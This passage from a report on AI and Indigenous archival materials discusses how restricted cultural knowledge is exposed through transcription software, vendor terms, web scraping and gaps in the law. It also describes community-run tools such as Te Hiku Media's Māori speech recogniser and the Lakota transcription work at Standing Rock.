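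The list of passages the software flags is also sensitive. A notice on a folder shows only that something among perhaps a hundred pages is private. The list would give the page, the line and probably the reason, which would be very useful to anyone looking for secrets. The Australian protocols of 1995 raised an early form of this problem when they proposed a national database of publications with secret or sacred content. The database would have helped librarians identify such books on their shelves, but also curious readers looking for them. An archive that uses flagging software should restrict the list at least as tightly as the pages.

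Archivists can identify some potentially restricted material without reading the pages. At the APS, Carpenter started from material that tribes had already raised concerns about and followed it to the papers of anthropologists known for studying private ceremonies, such as William Fenton and Elsie Clews Parsons. A collector's name, a date and a folder title can show which boxes archivists need to discuss with tribes first. This method would miss some material, and Carpenter thinks archives should admit that they cannot guarantee they have found everything.

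Flagging software could still help put pages in order for review. A community that has agreed to its use might want to see the most worrying pages first. A page the software misses does no harm while it waits its turn, but it can do harm if the archive treats the absence of a flag as permission to publish.

### When archives check

Several national institutions have published statements on how they will use AI. For restricted knowledge, the important question is whether staff look for community rules before the software processes a page, afterward, or never.

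Library and Archives Canada plans to use AI to recognise handwriting, write descriptions and link data, three of the steps at which the notebook's rule disappeared. Its position statement on AI promises to respect privacy, copyright and "creators' rights" but does not mention Indigenous peoples. The creator of a field notebook is normally the collector, so this protects the man who wrote the paragraph down but not the woman who told it to him. For the Indian Affairs letterbooks, the promised check for sensitive material was due only after the software had read the pages.

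The institution could correct this by extending its promise of human judgment in access decisions to cover decisions about what to transcribe, since making a handwritten page searchable affects access.

Australian institutions are more likely to name the issue. The National Library of Australia's *AI Framework* (2025) lists Indigenous cultural and intellectual property and Indigenous data sovereignty, alongside privacy and copyright, among the matters that affect its use of AI. This is better than not mentioning them, but the wording is too general to establish when staff should consult anyone. The National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* promises openness as the institution adopts AI. This would let a community find out which materials the software had processed, though possibly too late to object.

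The NFSA, Australia's national film and sound archive, is building its own tools to transcribe and summarise recordings and extract names. This keeps the recordings away from outside companies, but a woman on the staff could still receive a transcript of a song that only men may hear.

The American Philosophical Society (APS) checks before reproducing material it has already flagged. Its 2014 protocols were written for photocopies and photographs, but a ban on reproducing a folder presumably also covers scanning it for text recognition. Unflagged pages don't have this protection.

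AIATSIS has been stricter, but checking recordings first can cause problems. In 2009 a group of Tiwi women from islands north of Darwin wanted copies of old recordings of their people. Thieberger and colleagues quote an account by Genevieve Campbell, who worked with the group. AIATSIS would not digitise the recordings until elders had listened to them and assessed whether they needed restrictions, but the elders could not listen until AIATSIS had digitised them. When the elders travelled to Canberra, they found almost all the recordings unavailable because nobody could trace the copyright holders. Some files arrived eight months later.

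Requiring a check before anyone copied the tapes was a mistake, because the risk came from who would receive the copies. AIATSIS could have digitised the tapes and sent the only copies to the elders. Similarly, an archive can scan a notebook for a community before running any software on it.

The *ETHICS Framework*, by Rogers and colleagues, comes closest to checking for culturally restricted knowledge at the right time. It asks an archive to review material for such knowledge while still choosing what to turn into data, and to consult the community where appropriate. A project that treats restricted material as unrestricted gets the lowest of four ratings. Rogers and colleagues do not intend the framework as a compliance checklist, so an archive can rate itself badly and carry on. A funder could make it more effective by asking to see the completed assessment before paying for any scanning.

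## Vendor terms, web scraping and the law

When a community is willing to share a transcript, the company whose software made it may hold a copy, and the archive may offer another to anyone on its website. The archive has a contract with the company but not with most of the people and programs that copy text from the web. To control that copying, it depends on the law and on other people's willingness to respect its wishes.

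### What Transkribus may do with a page

READ-COOP, a cooperative in Innsbruck, Austria, runs Transkribus and puts its revenue back into the service. According to *READ-COOP and Transkribus*, the cooperative had 237 members in 35 countries by December 2024. An archive or a First Nation could become a member and gain some say in the cooperative's policies.

Under READ-COOP's *General Terms and Conditions* (2024), revised in May 2025, customers keep ownership of the images they upload, the transcripts, and the training data, meaning the images paired with corrected text. But they give READ-COOP a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use all of this to provide and improve its products. A page that a Lakota teacher has corrected could therefore help READ-COOP improve the software it sells to others. The cooperative promises not to publish a customer's material, or pass it to unauthorised outsiders,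 without the customer's consent.

It is less clear who controls a model that a customer has trained. *Transkribus*, a guide for language projects on the website Sunawi, tells readers that their trained models "remain yours". But the ownership clause in Transkribus's terms covers only the images, transcripts and training data, and the terms give customers no right to take a trained model away. Farr writes more accurately in Active History that the company keeps the model, which makes it hard to use outside Transkribus. She adds that the company also keeps clients' documents, which is only partly right, since clients still own them and can delete them.

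Even after a customer deletes pages, READ-COOP may keep copies of those that contain no personal data and go on using them to improve its services. Only authorised staff can access these copies. READ-COOP offers guaranteed deletion as a separate service and may charge for it. Customers who close their accounts can no longer ask for their training material back unless it contains personal data, so a project should download everything before closing its account.

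Customers may not upload personal data without signing an additional agreement, and they may not upload the most sensitive kinds at all. European Union law defines these kinds, which include information about health, religion and ethnic origin, and the law applies only to data about living people. A residential school register from 1955 that identifies children as Cree reveals the ethnic origin of people who may still be alive, so the standard terms would bar an archive from uploading it. The Sunawi guide suggests that the ban could also cover culturally sensitive material, but a sacred story that identifies no living person would fall outside it.

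Customers must also cover READ-COOP's losses if someone makes a claim over the pages they uploaded, and the usual limit on their liability does not apply. If a small language office uploads a dead linguist's field notes and the linguist's heirs still hold the copyright, the office takes on this risk and may well not notice.

An archive can reduce most of these problems by choosing a different version of the service. READ-COOP will install Transkribus on a customer's own isolated machine. The Transkribus interface for other software deletes the images shortly after processing them in Austria or Germany. READ-COOP can also agree to different terms in writing, including by email. An archive could ask it not to use the pages to improve Transkribus and to delete the trained model when the project ends. Without such an agreement, a First Nation in Canada would usually have to bring a complaint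 before a court in Innsbruck.

### General-purpose AI services

Companies that offer general-purpose models often handle data from free and paid accounts differently. In 2025, Google could use pages sent through the unpaid version of its Gemini programming interface to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. It promised not to use paying customers' pages this way, though it kept them for a limited time to check for abuse. OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off, but it did not train on material from its programming interface or business accounts unless the customer agreed.

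A volunteer who photographs a notebook page and asks a free chatbot to read it may therefore give away more than a museum that pays to process ten thousand pages. The volunteer probably thinks they are just getting help with a difficult word. Archives can prevent this by telling reading-room visitors which programs they may use, just as many already have rules about cameras.

OpenAI's customers could also fine-tune a private version of one of its models and later delete it, but not download it. A community that relied on such a model would lose it if the company withdrew the base model. This drawback is more serious than with Transkribus, which exists to serve archives and has little reason to stop supporting old handwriting.

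A court order may also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for several months. The companies often revise their terms, so an archive should save a dated copy of the version it accepted and check the current version before sending another batch.

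### Why developers want old pages

Developers who have already trained on most of the web's text are turning to documents. In *olmOCR*, Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) describe PDFs as a potential source of trillions of new tokens. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI built a free tool that turns PDFs into clean text. They trained it on 260,000 pages, some handwritten or poorly scanned, from more than 100,000 PDFs collected from the web.

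The tool converts a million pages for about $190. At that price, someone could process the 600,000 pages of the Indian Affairs letterbooks for about $114 and all 41 million pages on the Héritage website for under $8,000. The transcripts would contain many errors, particularly in the handwriting, and these estimates leave out the work of downloading the images. Still, publishing page images while withholding the transcripts no longer protects the collections much.

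A developer could leave out every collection whose community objects without measurably weakening its model in English. At 400 tokens a page, a trillion tokens would fill 2.5 billion pages, and the letterbooks would supply about 0.02% of them. But a few thousand pages may be most of the text that exists in a small language, and a developer that wants its model to handle that language has good reason to seek out those pages.

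### How crawlers reach a collection

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Developers then remove menus and other clutter, discard duplicates and combine the rest into a training set. This cleaning may also remove the warning above a story or the catalogue note naming the family it belongs to. The blogger rawveg observes in *Scraped Without Asking* that none of this requires malice or even knowledge that the material is Indigenous.

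Much of what crawlers can reach is material that outsiders gathered without consent and institutions later digitised (UBC CTLT Indigenous Initiatives, *AI Reflections*, 2025). An archive that opened a collection in 2010 probably expected students and genealogists to use it.

Junker's *Data-mining and Extraction* (2024) describes data mining of the shared online resources for Algonquian languages, including the dictionaries whose managers have demanded that AI repositories delete their data. The Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence, which publishes Cherokee manuscripts, has faced the same issue. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026) argues that extraction for language models now affects all digital archives.

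The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* reports that aggressive scrapers also overwhelm the sites they copy. A company can buy more servers, but a dictionary run by two linguists might have to take its search page offline, so learners could no longer use it.

It is usually hard to prove that a model was trained on a particular archive. Developers rarely publish a full list of what they copied, and if a model reproduces a sentence from a Lakota story, the sentence may have come from a book. Meta's speech models are an exception because the company named its sources.

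### The Meta speech models

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built speech models from recordings of people reading the New Testament. The team downloaded about 55,000 hours of audio in 1,362 languages from Faith Comes By Hearing and two other Bible websites. It could match the audio to written text, verse by verse, for 1,107 languages. It then trained one speech-to-text model for all of these languages and a separate text-to-speech model for each.

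Those languages include the four Indigenous languages of Canada whose speakers, according to Pine and the two language organisations, never agreed to the models. Most of the recordings had a single reader, which Meta's team considered an advantage for speech synthesis. A text-to-speech model trained on one person's readings will tend to sound like that person, and in a small community people may recognise the voice of a neighbour or a late grandmother.

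The readers had agreed to read scripture aloud for their own people, not to let strangers make their voices read any sentence they like. *MaSS* (2019), which used the same publisher's recordings, reports that only native speakers took part and that the publisher consulted the communities about whether to add background music.

The ethics section of Meta's paper mostly discusses whether the New Testament is too sacred for machine learning. The team consulted Christian ethicists, who thought most Christians would not object. Nobody in that discussion represented the people recorded reading the text aloud. The team also consulted native speakers of a few languages about religious bias in the output, but could not find speakers for most of the languages in its study.

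It is also unclear whether the voices are any good. Meta had its own speech-recognition models transcribe the artificial speech, and counted a voice as good if at most 5% of the characters were wrong. By this measure 945 of the 1,107 voices passed, including 125 of the 144 for North America. But Meta had trained those models on the same recordings as the voices, and it did not require the people who rated how natural the samples sounded to speak the language, so a fluent speaker might reject a voice that passed both tests.

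The legal complaint is that Meta apparently broke the terms of the publisher, Faith Comes By Hearing. The publisher's *License* (2021) is a contract that binds developers who get recordings through its programming interface. If Meta copied the files from the ordinary website, the complaint would rest on the website's terms of use. Either way, the publisher would be the one to sue, and a Cree or Ojibwe reader whose voice is in the model is not a party to the contract.

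In 2022 the National Research Council of Canada took a different approach, funding a project to build text-to-speech voices for teachers of Indigenous languages. The project covered far fewer languages than Meta's, but organisations that teach the languages took part, including the Mohawk language school Onkwawenna Kentyohkwa, an Indigenous-run university and the W̱SÁNEĆ School Board in British Columbia.

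Meta's later work is better on this point. With UNESCO, it invited partners to contribute at least ten hours of transcribed recordings and 200 translated sentences. ETCentric's *Meta Adds Indigenous Languages to Speech and Translation AI* reports that the government of Nunavut joined. Meta plans to release the resulting models as open source, so partners have to accept that anyone can reuse them, even in ways the partners dislike. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a later Meta speech system for more than 1,600 languages, acknowledges that community partners want large companies to invest in creating and maintaining language data as well as using it. It also warns that payment does not solve every problem, because some communities prefer to volunteer and others may feel financial pressure to contribute.

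### What an archive can put on its website

The simplest measure is a page of terms that forbids scraping or AI training. For example, API.Bible, a different Bible provider, bars developers who use its service from training generative models on the texts without written permission from both the service and the rights holder (*What If I Want to Train AI With a Copyright Bible?*). This rule is easier to enforce than a notice at the foot of a web page because developers have to accept an agreement before they get access. With only a notice, a company can argue that its crawler never agreed to anything.

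An archive can also post a **robots.txt** file on its site, which lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. The file can name particular crawlers, so the archive can ask a company's training crawler to stay away and still let a search engine list the site. Compliance is voluntary, and the file does not affect copies already made or PDFs that readers have posted elsewhere. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published huge copies of the web for years, may have copied a page long before the archive tried to block crawlers.

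A login wall is much more effective because an ordinary crawler has no password. It also strengthens the archive's legal position. In a dispute between LinkedIn and a company that analysed its users' public profiles, a US appeals court found in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not break the federal law on computer hacking. Breaking into a password-protected site can. But a login wall inconveniences the readers an archive most wants to reach, including elders who struggle with passwords, and it does not stop a registered reader from pasting a page into a chatbot.

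For most collections, a login that takes a minute to set up and asks people to accept a few plain rules seems a fair compromise. Pine and the two organisations recommend combining terms of use with anti-scraping measures. They also ask companies to help build better protective software, which suggests they consider the existing tools inadequate.

Traditional Knowledge Labels could in principle serve as a signal to crawlers too, but their icons and text are meant for people, and nothing obliges crawler operators to check for them. A Passamaquoddy recording copied to another website would lose its Labels unless someone also copied the catalogue field that holds them.

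### Copyright and text mining

Copyright is the strongest legal tool against unauthorised copying, but the storyteller usually doesn't own it, and in many collections nobody does. An archive cannot revive an expired copyright by adding a licence to a scan. Copyright owners use Creative Commons licences to allow reuse on certain conditions, but a ban on commercial use in such a licence has no legal force over text in the public domain, or where the law allows copying without permission.

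When an elder translates a public-domain story herself, the translation is a new work with its own copyright, which she or her nation can own. In the United States, an accurate transcript usually gets no copyright because it adds nothing original, and a translation produced entirely by a machine gets none either. So a tribe that cannot stop anyone from copying Ella Deloria's typescripts could still refuse to license its own English translations of them.

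Where copyright does exist, countries disagree about whether AI training needs permission. The main positions are:

- The European Union lets anyone mine text that they can lawfully reach, unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. For text online, the reservation has to be in a form that software can read. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mining for scientific research may go ahead regardless of any reservation.
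- In the United States, companies rely on fair use, a general exception that courts apply case by case. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had not broken the law by training on books without permission. One of them held that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a library. The other ruled for Meta largely because the authors had not shown damage to their sales, and thought that authors with better evidence would often win.
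- Canada has no specific exception for text mining, and rights holders want to keep it that way. A witness whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca told members of Parliament that training requires licences and that new exceptions would be unfair.
- Australia's government said in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text-mining exception.

Requiring a licence would help some Indigenous authors and publishers. But it would do little for the people whose words are in old notebooks, because a company would ask the collector's heirs or the museum for the licence. An heir in Boston could then legally sell what a storyteller in South Dakota told a visitor in 1931.

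The European rule has a similar weakness. Only the copyright owner can reserve the right to mine, so a community's Label does not legally reserve that right unless the owner adopts it. An archive that owns the copyright in its collector's notebooks could make the reservation on the community's behalf.

### Privacy law

Privacy law gives some protection to living people in the records. In 2021 Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview AI had broken the law by scraping billions of photographs from the internet for face recognition, and rejected its defence that the photographs were public. A survivor whose childhood medical details turned up in a scraped school file could cite that decision in a complaint. The federal commissioner can investigate and make findings but cannot fine companies, so the survivor might eventually need to go to court.

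Privacy protection ends at death or a limited time after it. Under Canada's Privacy Act, which covers federal institutions, information about a person stops counting as personal twenty years after she dies. Her grandchildren may still care a great deal about what an official wrote about her, but that gives them no claim under the Act, and an Indigenous people has no standing under it as a group.

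Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* summarises a session at which panellists said that data protection rules complicate collecting data from Indigenous communities. Speakers at the same session insisted on free, prior and informed consent. The two concerns are compatible if the complaint is about paperwork that stops a community from sharing its own recordings, but they conflict if a company wants to collect those recordings without asking.

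### The Declaration, a treaty and the EU's AI Act

Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples comes closest to the protection communities want. It recognises a right to cultural heritage, including oral traditions, literature and the intellectual property in them, so it would cover a sacred story that copyright does not. However, it places no direct duty on companies, and a community would need a national law before it could take a scraper to court.

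Canada has gone further than most countries in implementing the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. A 2021 federal act requires the government to bring Canadian laws into line with the Declaration, in consultation with Indigenous peoples, and copyright law is an obvious candidate for revision. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) points to Colombia's Law 1381, which recognises Indigenous communities' right to control their intellectual property, including language data. A Colombian community would still have trouble enforcing that right against a developer with no office in the country.

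The World Intellectual Property Organization's 2024 treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge requires people who apply for patents based on genetic resources, such as a plant, to disclose where the resources came from. If the invention is based on associated traditional knowledge, they must name the Indigenous people who provided it. A drug company might use a language model to find a remedy in a digitised notebook and apply for a patent on it. In a country that had joined the treaty, the company would have to name the source if it knew it, but the model's answer may not include the source. The treaty has no rule against training on the notebook, and it doesn't cover stories, songs or letters.

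The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they trained them. They must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including rights holders' reservations against text mining, and must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to obey robots.txt, but Meta refused to sign it.

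Archives in Canada or New Zealand can benefit from the EU copyright duty, because their reservations may influence a developer that wants to sell in Europe. But the duty does not cover public-domain text. The Commission's summary template is also too coarse to help small sites. It asks large developers to name the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content taken, and a Kwak'wala dictionary would rarely be among them.

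International statements on AI offer less. Miacel Spotted Elk reported that the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 contains no protections for Indigenous data. AI was among the subjects of the UN Expert Mechanism's July 2026 session (Paterson and Phillips, *As climate and conflict collide, Indigenous leaders confront overlapping crises at the UN*, 2026). In September 2026, UNU-IAS's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* presented an article by two UNU-IAS researchers calling for Indigenous data sovereignty to be central to AI governance. Such calls may influence future law, but a museum cannot use them to make a company delete data.

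### Recent national measures

Recent legal changes in the four countries with the largest English-language literature on Indigenous data have dealt mainly with privacy and transparency. New Zealand amended its Privacy Act in 2025 to require organisations, from May 2026, to tell people when they collect information about them from someone else. The requirement exempts publicly available information, which is most of what a crawler finds.

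California has required developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data since January 2026. A tribe there could learn from the description whether a company used web archives or bought data, but not whether it copied a particular oral history. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. At a 2026 event reported in BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, acknowledged the "scar tissue" that the government's use of data has left with Indigenous communities. In Australia, keeping the existing copyright rules protects living Aboriginal writers and artists better than it protects people whose words were recorded in a 1920s notebook.

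None of these measures lets an Indigenous people object to AI training on a text just because it contains that people's knowledge. A legislature could create such a right without changing copyright for everyone else. For example, it could require public archives to get a people's agreement before releasing restricted or sacred material in bulk. Archives are far easier to find and supervise than the companies running crawlers.

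### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a vendor | Uses of the pages that the contract rules out | Uses it allows, such as "improving" the service | The archive, in the court the contract names |
| Website terms | Companies that accepted them to get access | Crawlers that never agreed | The website's owner |
| robots.txt | Crawlers that choose to obey | Other crawlers and earlier copies | Nobody directly; it may count as a copyright reservation in the EU |
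| Login wall | Ordinary crawlers | Registered users who pass on copies | The website's owner |
| TK Labels | People willing to respect them | Software, which has no duty to read them | Nobody, unless a contract or policy adopts them |
| Open licence with conditions | Uses that need the copyright owner's permission | Public-domain text and uses the law exempts | The copyright owner |
| Copyright | Copying that no exception covers | Expired works and most storytellers' interests | The copyright owner |
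| Privacy law | Some uses of living people's information | The dead, and knowledge that names nobody | The person concerned and a regulator |
| Article 31 of the UN Declaration | Little, until a state writes it into law | Private companies | National courts, where a law allows it |
| 2024 WIPO treaty | Patents that hide where knowledge came from | Stories, songs and AI training | Patent offices in member countries |
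| EU AI Act | Disregard of copyright reservations | Public-domain text and small sources | The European Commission |

A community appears in the last column only if it owns the website, the copyright or the contract. Communities have responded by running their own websites and writing their own licences. When a distant archive holds the pages, the best substitute for ownership is a written agreement that requires the archive to use its powers when the community asks.

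The controls also work much better before publication than after. According to the Open Source Initiative, individuals have no realistic way to remove their data from a trained model. A developer could leave the text out of its next model but has no duty to, and anyone who downloaded an open model still has the old one.

### The case for leaving text open

Many people who care about Indigenous languages want more text online. Meta defends its speech project by pointing out that nearly half of the world's languages are in danger of disappearing and that most have no speech technology. Tatuyo, an Amazonian language, has only a few hundred speakers, too few for any company to make money from it. Digital Watch's panellists also observed that technology companies see little profit in such languages. If a phone works only in Spanish or English, children will use those languages on it.

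Openness also helps research. People can check a public test set, improve on the results and find mistakes in a transcript. A linguist in Mexico can compare a Nahuatl text in Paris with one in Texas without asking two committees for permission, and members of a community with no archive of its own may find their grandparents' letters online.

The strongest argument against communities withholding their own writing from AI training is that models may then learn about the potlatch from the Indian agents who enforced the ban on it. A child who asks a chatbot about her people could get a summary of the Department of Indian Affairs' opinions.

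However, scraping is a poor way to prevent this. Copying more text about a people does not make the text accurate, and web pages in a small language are not always good examples of it. *The Ethical Question* (2024) reports that Indigenous-language text on the web does not reliably follow the current written standard, that the web is full of text produced by language models, and that developers often cannot read what goes into their models or comes out of them. A model would probably learn more about a community from a few hundred pages chosen by speakers, with an explanation of who wrote them, than from everything a crawler could find.

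Amber Craig told Hill that when Māori give their data to companies, the value goes offshore and the companies "sell it back to our own people". A family might pay a monthly fee for a chatbot that answers questions about its genealogy from records its own ancestors gave to a government survey. An open licence cannot prevent this, because it gives a large company the same permission as a village school, and the company has far more computing power to make use of the records.

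The language-survival argument is also weaker for archival stories than for everyday speech. A phone keyboard or speech recogniser needs ordinary sentences about things like shopping and the weather, which people can record now, with consent. It doesn't need a winter story that belongs to one family. The Logic reports that Kwak'wala stories pass down through family lines, and that some families may not consent to turning them into data even when the software would save elders months of work.

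A community can therefore set different rules for different materials. It might publish newspapers and land letters in full, give a university 500 everyday sentences under a contract, and keep the stories behind a login. Hawaiian newspapers are good candidates for open access because their writers published them for anyone to read. Where people disagree, they can start with a login and remove it later, though they will have fewer readers in the meantime.

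## Tools that communities run themselves

When a community runs the software on its own computer, no vendor receives the pages, so the community does not have to trust one to delete them. The community also decides who may read the transcripts and who may keep a model trained on them. But it takes on work that a company would otherwise do, such as keeping the website running and finding the money for it.

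### Transcribing Lakota and Dakota at Standing Rock

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation spans the border between North and South Dakota, has an online archive called Wóoyake, a word for stories and teachings. It holds newspaper articles and manuscripts from as early as the 1870s, radio broadcasts and interviews from the 1950s on, and videos from the 1990s on, according to DELAMAN's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Language and Culture Institute*. Partners such as the Minnesota Historical Society digitise the originals, and experts from Standing Rock catalogue them.

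The site uses Mukurtu, so the tribe's own protocols determine what the public can see. According to *Standing Rock*, by Kanopi, the company that built the current site, community stewards approve material, and people learning the language can help catalogue and transcribe it.

Wright and colleagues describe how people transcribe Lakota documents. The transcribers upload a scan of the page to Transkribus, which draws boxes around the text and produces a draft. They correct the boxes and then the characters, convert the text into a modern spelling, and gloss it, writing the meaning under each word. On Wóoyake, a viewer links the finished transcript to the scan, so a student who searches for a word can see it on the original page.

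Only the Transkribus step requires sending the page to a company, and a small model could replace that step. GLM-OCR, the model behind the best Lakota results, has 0.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.8 gigabytes. Once the file is downloaded, the computer can be disconnected from the internet, because the program reads images from the disk and writes text back to it. The community can also keep using its copy if the developer stops offering the model.

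Wright and colleagues chose models that could run on an ordinary processor in seconds, and the trained GLM-OCR made far fewer mistakes than the trained version of Transkribus. Deloria's Lakota pages have about 21 lines each, so if a line takes five seconds, a desktop computer could read 1,000 pages in about 29 hours. Correcting the drafts would take much longer. If each page needed a hundred corrections at five seconds each, plus ten minutes to check it against the scan, one person would need about 300 hours for 1,000 pages. These are guesses, but they suggest that a project will run short of fluent readers long before it runs short of computing power.

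Training the model takes more skill than running it. Two of the researchers drew the boxes and typed the 44 pages in Label Studio, a free program, using a Lakota keyboard layout so that both entered the same diacritics. Someone then has to run the training, probably on a computer with a good graphics card. A tribal college might have both the computer and someone who can do this, but a two-person language office probably would not.

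Nobody has reported that the Lakota transcribers have switched to the local model. In Transkribus, they can move a box, fix a word and save the page. The study measured how well models transcribe text, but a model without a similar editing program would be of little use to a teacher.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

The best-documented example of a community building its own language software is the speech software of Te Hiku Media, a radio station and technology organisation in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, according to a media release from RNZ, the national public broadcaster.

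*Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) traces Te Hiku's work back to cases before the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of New Zealand's 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown. In 1986 the Tribunal agreed that the Māori language is a taonga, or treasure. Later claims concerned the radio spectrum, and one over 4G phone frequencies helped to fund Te Hiku's speech research. Few other Indigenous broadcasters could draw on a source of funding like this.

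*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, gives Te Hiku's own account of the software. Since the 1990s the station has broadcast interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori, and it kept the recordings. Staff wanted to make this archive searchable, but they needed permission for any speech they trained a model on. They ran a campaign in which community members contributed nearly 400 hours of labelled speech, and they trained the first recogniser on it. Later they trained a new model from scratch on their own data to handle both Māori and New Zealand English. It has 120 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as OpenAI's Whisper.

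The team's first transcribers spelled words inconsistently, so its language experts wrote guidelines on spelling, numbers and how to divide up speech. One person now transcribes each recording and a senior expert reviews the transcript.

The word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser, the share of words it gets wrong, fell from 27% in the first version to 10%. A handwriting recogniser with a character error rate of 2% would get about the same share of five-letter words wrong. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. NVIDIA supplied the processors and has an interest in presenting the project favourably, but its figure for Māori is close to Te Hiku's own.

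Te Hiku made its own test because it found the public ones poor. The Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech benchmark, had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori badly. The translator had also used a word for physical or emotional weight to describe heavy traffic. Te Hiku's test has 37 speakers, including four born before 1930, whose speech the team most wants the software to understand.

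As the recogniser got better at transcribing the elders' speech, its results on FLEURS got worse. Duncan and colleagues take this as further evidence that FLEURS does not suit their purpose. The recogniser may also have become weaker on formal, written-style Māori, which some users will need. It lost a little accuracy on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech, which the team accepted because the elders' speech was the priority, though a company serving customers might not have.

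To protect the community's sovereignty over the recordings, Te Hiku does not release its test, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. But others working on Māori speech recognition contact the team to collaborate and share tools and benchmarks.

### A licence based on guardianship

NVIDIA reports that Te Hiku Media trains its models on eight NVIDIA A100 processors in its own building. The organisation controls who uses the resulting tools through a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription website. In IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones says, "In the digital world, data is like land." Te Hiku reasons that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from freely available tools, so releasing everything mainly helps people who are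 already ahead.

People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain their guardians and choose whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its software. This is more protective than Transkribus's standard terms, which give the company that right automatically. Users may not build Māori datasets or language models with Kaituhi. Mahelona says the licence also forbids uses that would help someone surveil, discriminate against or persecute people.

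Rongo, an app through which people can donate their speech, has a different arrangement. Its version of the licence makes Te Hiku Media the guardian of the recordings and lets it train its own models on them, for purposes that fit Māori values and help the language. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership. A speaker may therefore own her recording while Te Hiku decides how to use it, and she would need to know what happens if she changes her mind.

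Like any contract, the licence binds only people who accept it, so Te Hiku probably gets more protection from keeping the recordings on its own servers. The licence is still valuable because honest partners can learn from it what Te Hiku expects before they ask for anything.

Other communities may not copy the Kaitiakitanga License without Te Hiku's approval. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) points them to a practical guide to writing their own. According to the page, the team is too small to answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities.

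### What carries over to manuscripts

An archive of Lakota letters could copy Te Hiku's methods. It could write spelling guidelines before anyone starts typing, have a second reader check each transcript, and test the software on the pages that matter most to the community. Like Kaituhi's licence, its agreement with a family could let the family decide whether its pages may be used to improve the software.

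The data are harder to reproduce. At the speaking rate in Te Hiku's test recordings, 400 hours of speech contains more than three million words, while the Lakota study's 44 pages contain perhaps 8,000. A radio station can ask its listeners to record more sentences, but volunteers transcribing the letters of a writer who died in 1940 are limited to the pages that exist. Māori also has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers who could contribute, compared with about 2,000 speakers of Lakota. For these reasons, the Lakota team adapted an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

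Names also cause problems in both cases. RNZ's media release lists conditions for handling recordings. One requires a review of how accurately the tools transcribe names that people no longer use, and another forbids any reuse of the recordings that the parties have not agreed to. An archive could use both conditions, almost unchanged, in an agreement about handwritten letters.

### Questions about Wororra notebooks

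*How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* (Vaughan and Woolagoodja, 2026) describes how researchers in Western Australia have used a commercial AI system to work with records of the Wororra people of the Kimberley, in the state's north. Elizabeth Vaughan is a rock art researcher at the University of Western Australia. Francis Woolagoodja is a grandson of Sam Woolagoodja, a Wororra lawman who worked for decades with linguists, anthropologists and filmmakers. Their records are now held by institutions across Australia, far from the community.

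Vaughan and Sam's descendants set out to gather this material. They used Anthropic's Claude to read the difficult handwriting in old field notebooks, compare family trees across sources and organise hundreds of scans. They report doing in hours work that normally takes months.

They then told Claude to answer only from a chosen set of sources, so that they could ask questions about Wororra culture in ordinary English. The set included published research, checked archival documents and records that the community had approved. Vaughan and Woolagoodja describe it as material "we trusted", which suggests that the project team made the selection. It is unclear whether anyone outside the team reviewed the whole set, including the published research, which can contain knowledge that should never have been printed.

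So far, the users have been researchers. Vaughan and Woolagoodja are developing an idea for a closed system that the community would govern, using sources it has endorsed. Young people living in town could use it to ask about their heritage. Vaughan and Woolagoodja acknowledge that general-purpose AI does not understand restrictions based on gender, age or ceremonial authority. The new system would therefore need a way to identify who is asking.

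The project's accuracy is also unknown, because Vaughan and Woolagoodja give no error counts. Restricting the sources makes an answer easier to check, but a model can still mix up two people in the same notebook. Such errors matter a great deal in family trees, which help determine who speaks for Country, a people's ancestral lands and waters. Descendants could write fifty questions whose answers they already know and count how many the system gets wrong.

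The Wororra project has less community control than Te Hiku because a company runs the model and processes the pages. But it took far less money and equipment to start. A community could begin this way with records it is willing to share, then move the work to its own machine before adding anything private.

### A data commons with Microsoft at the table

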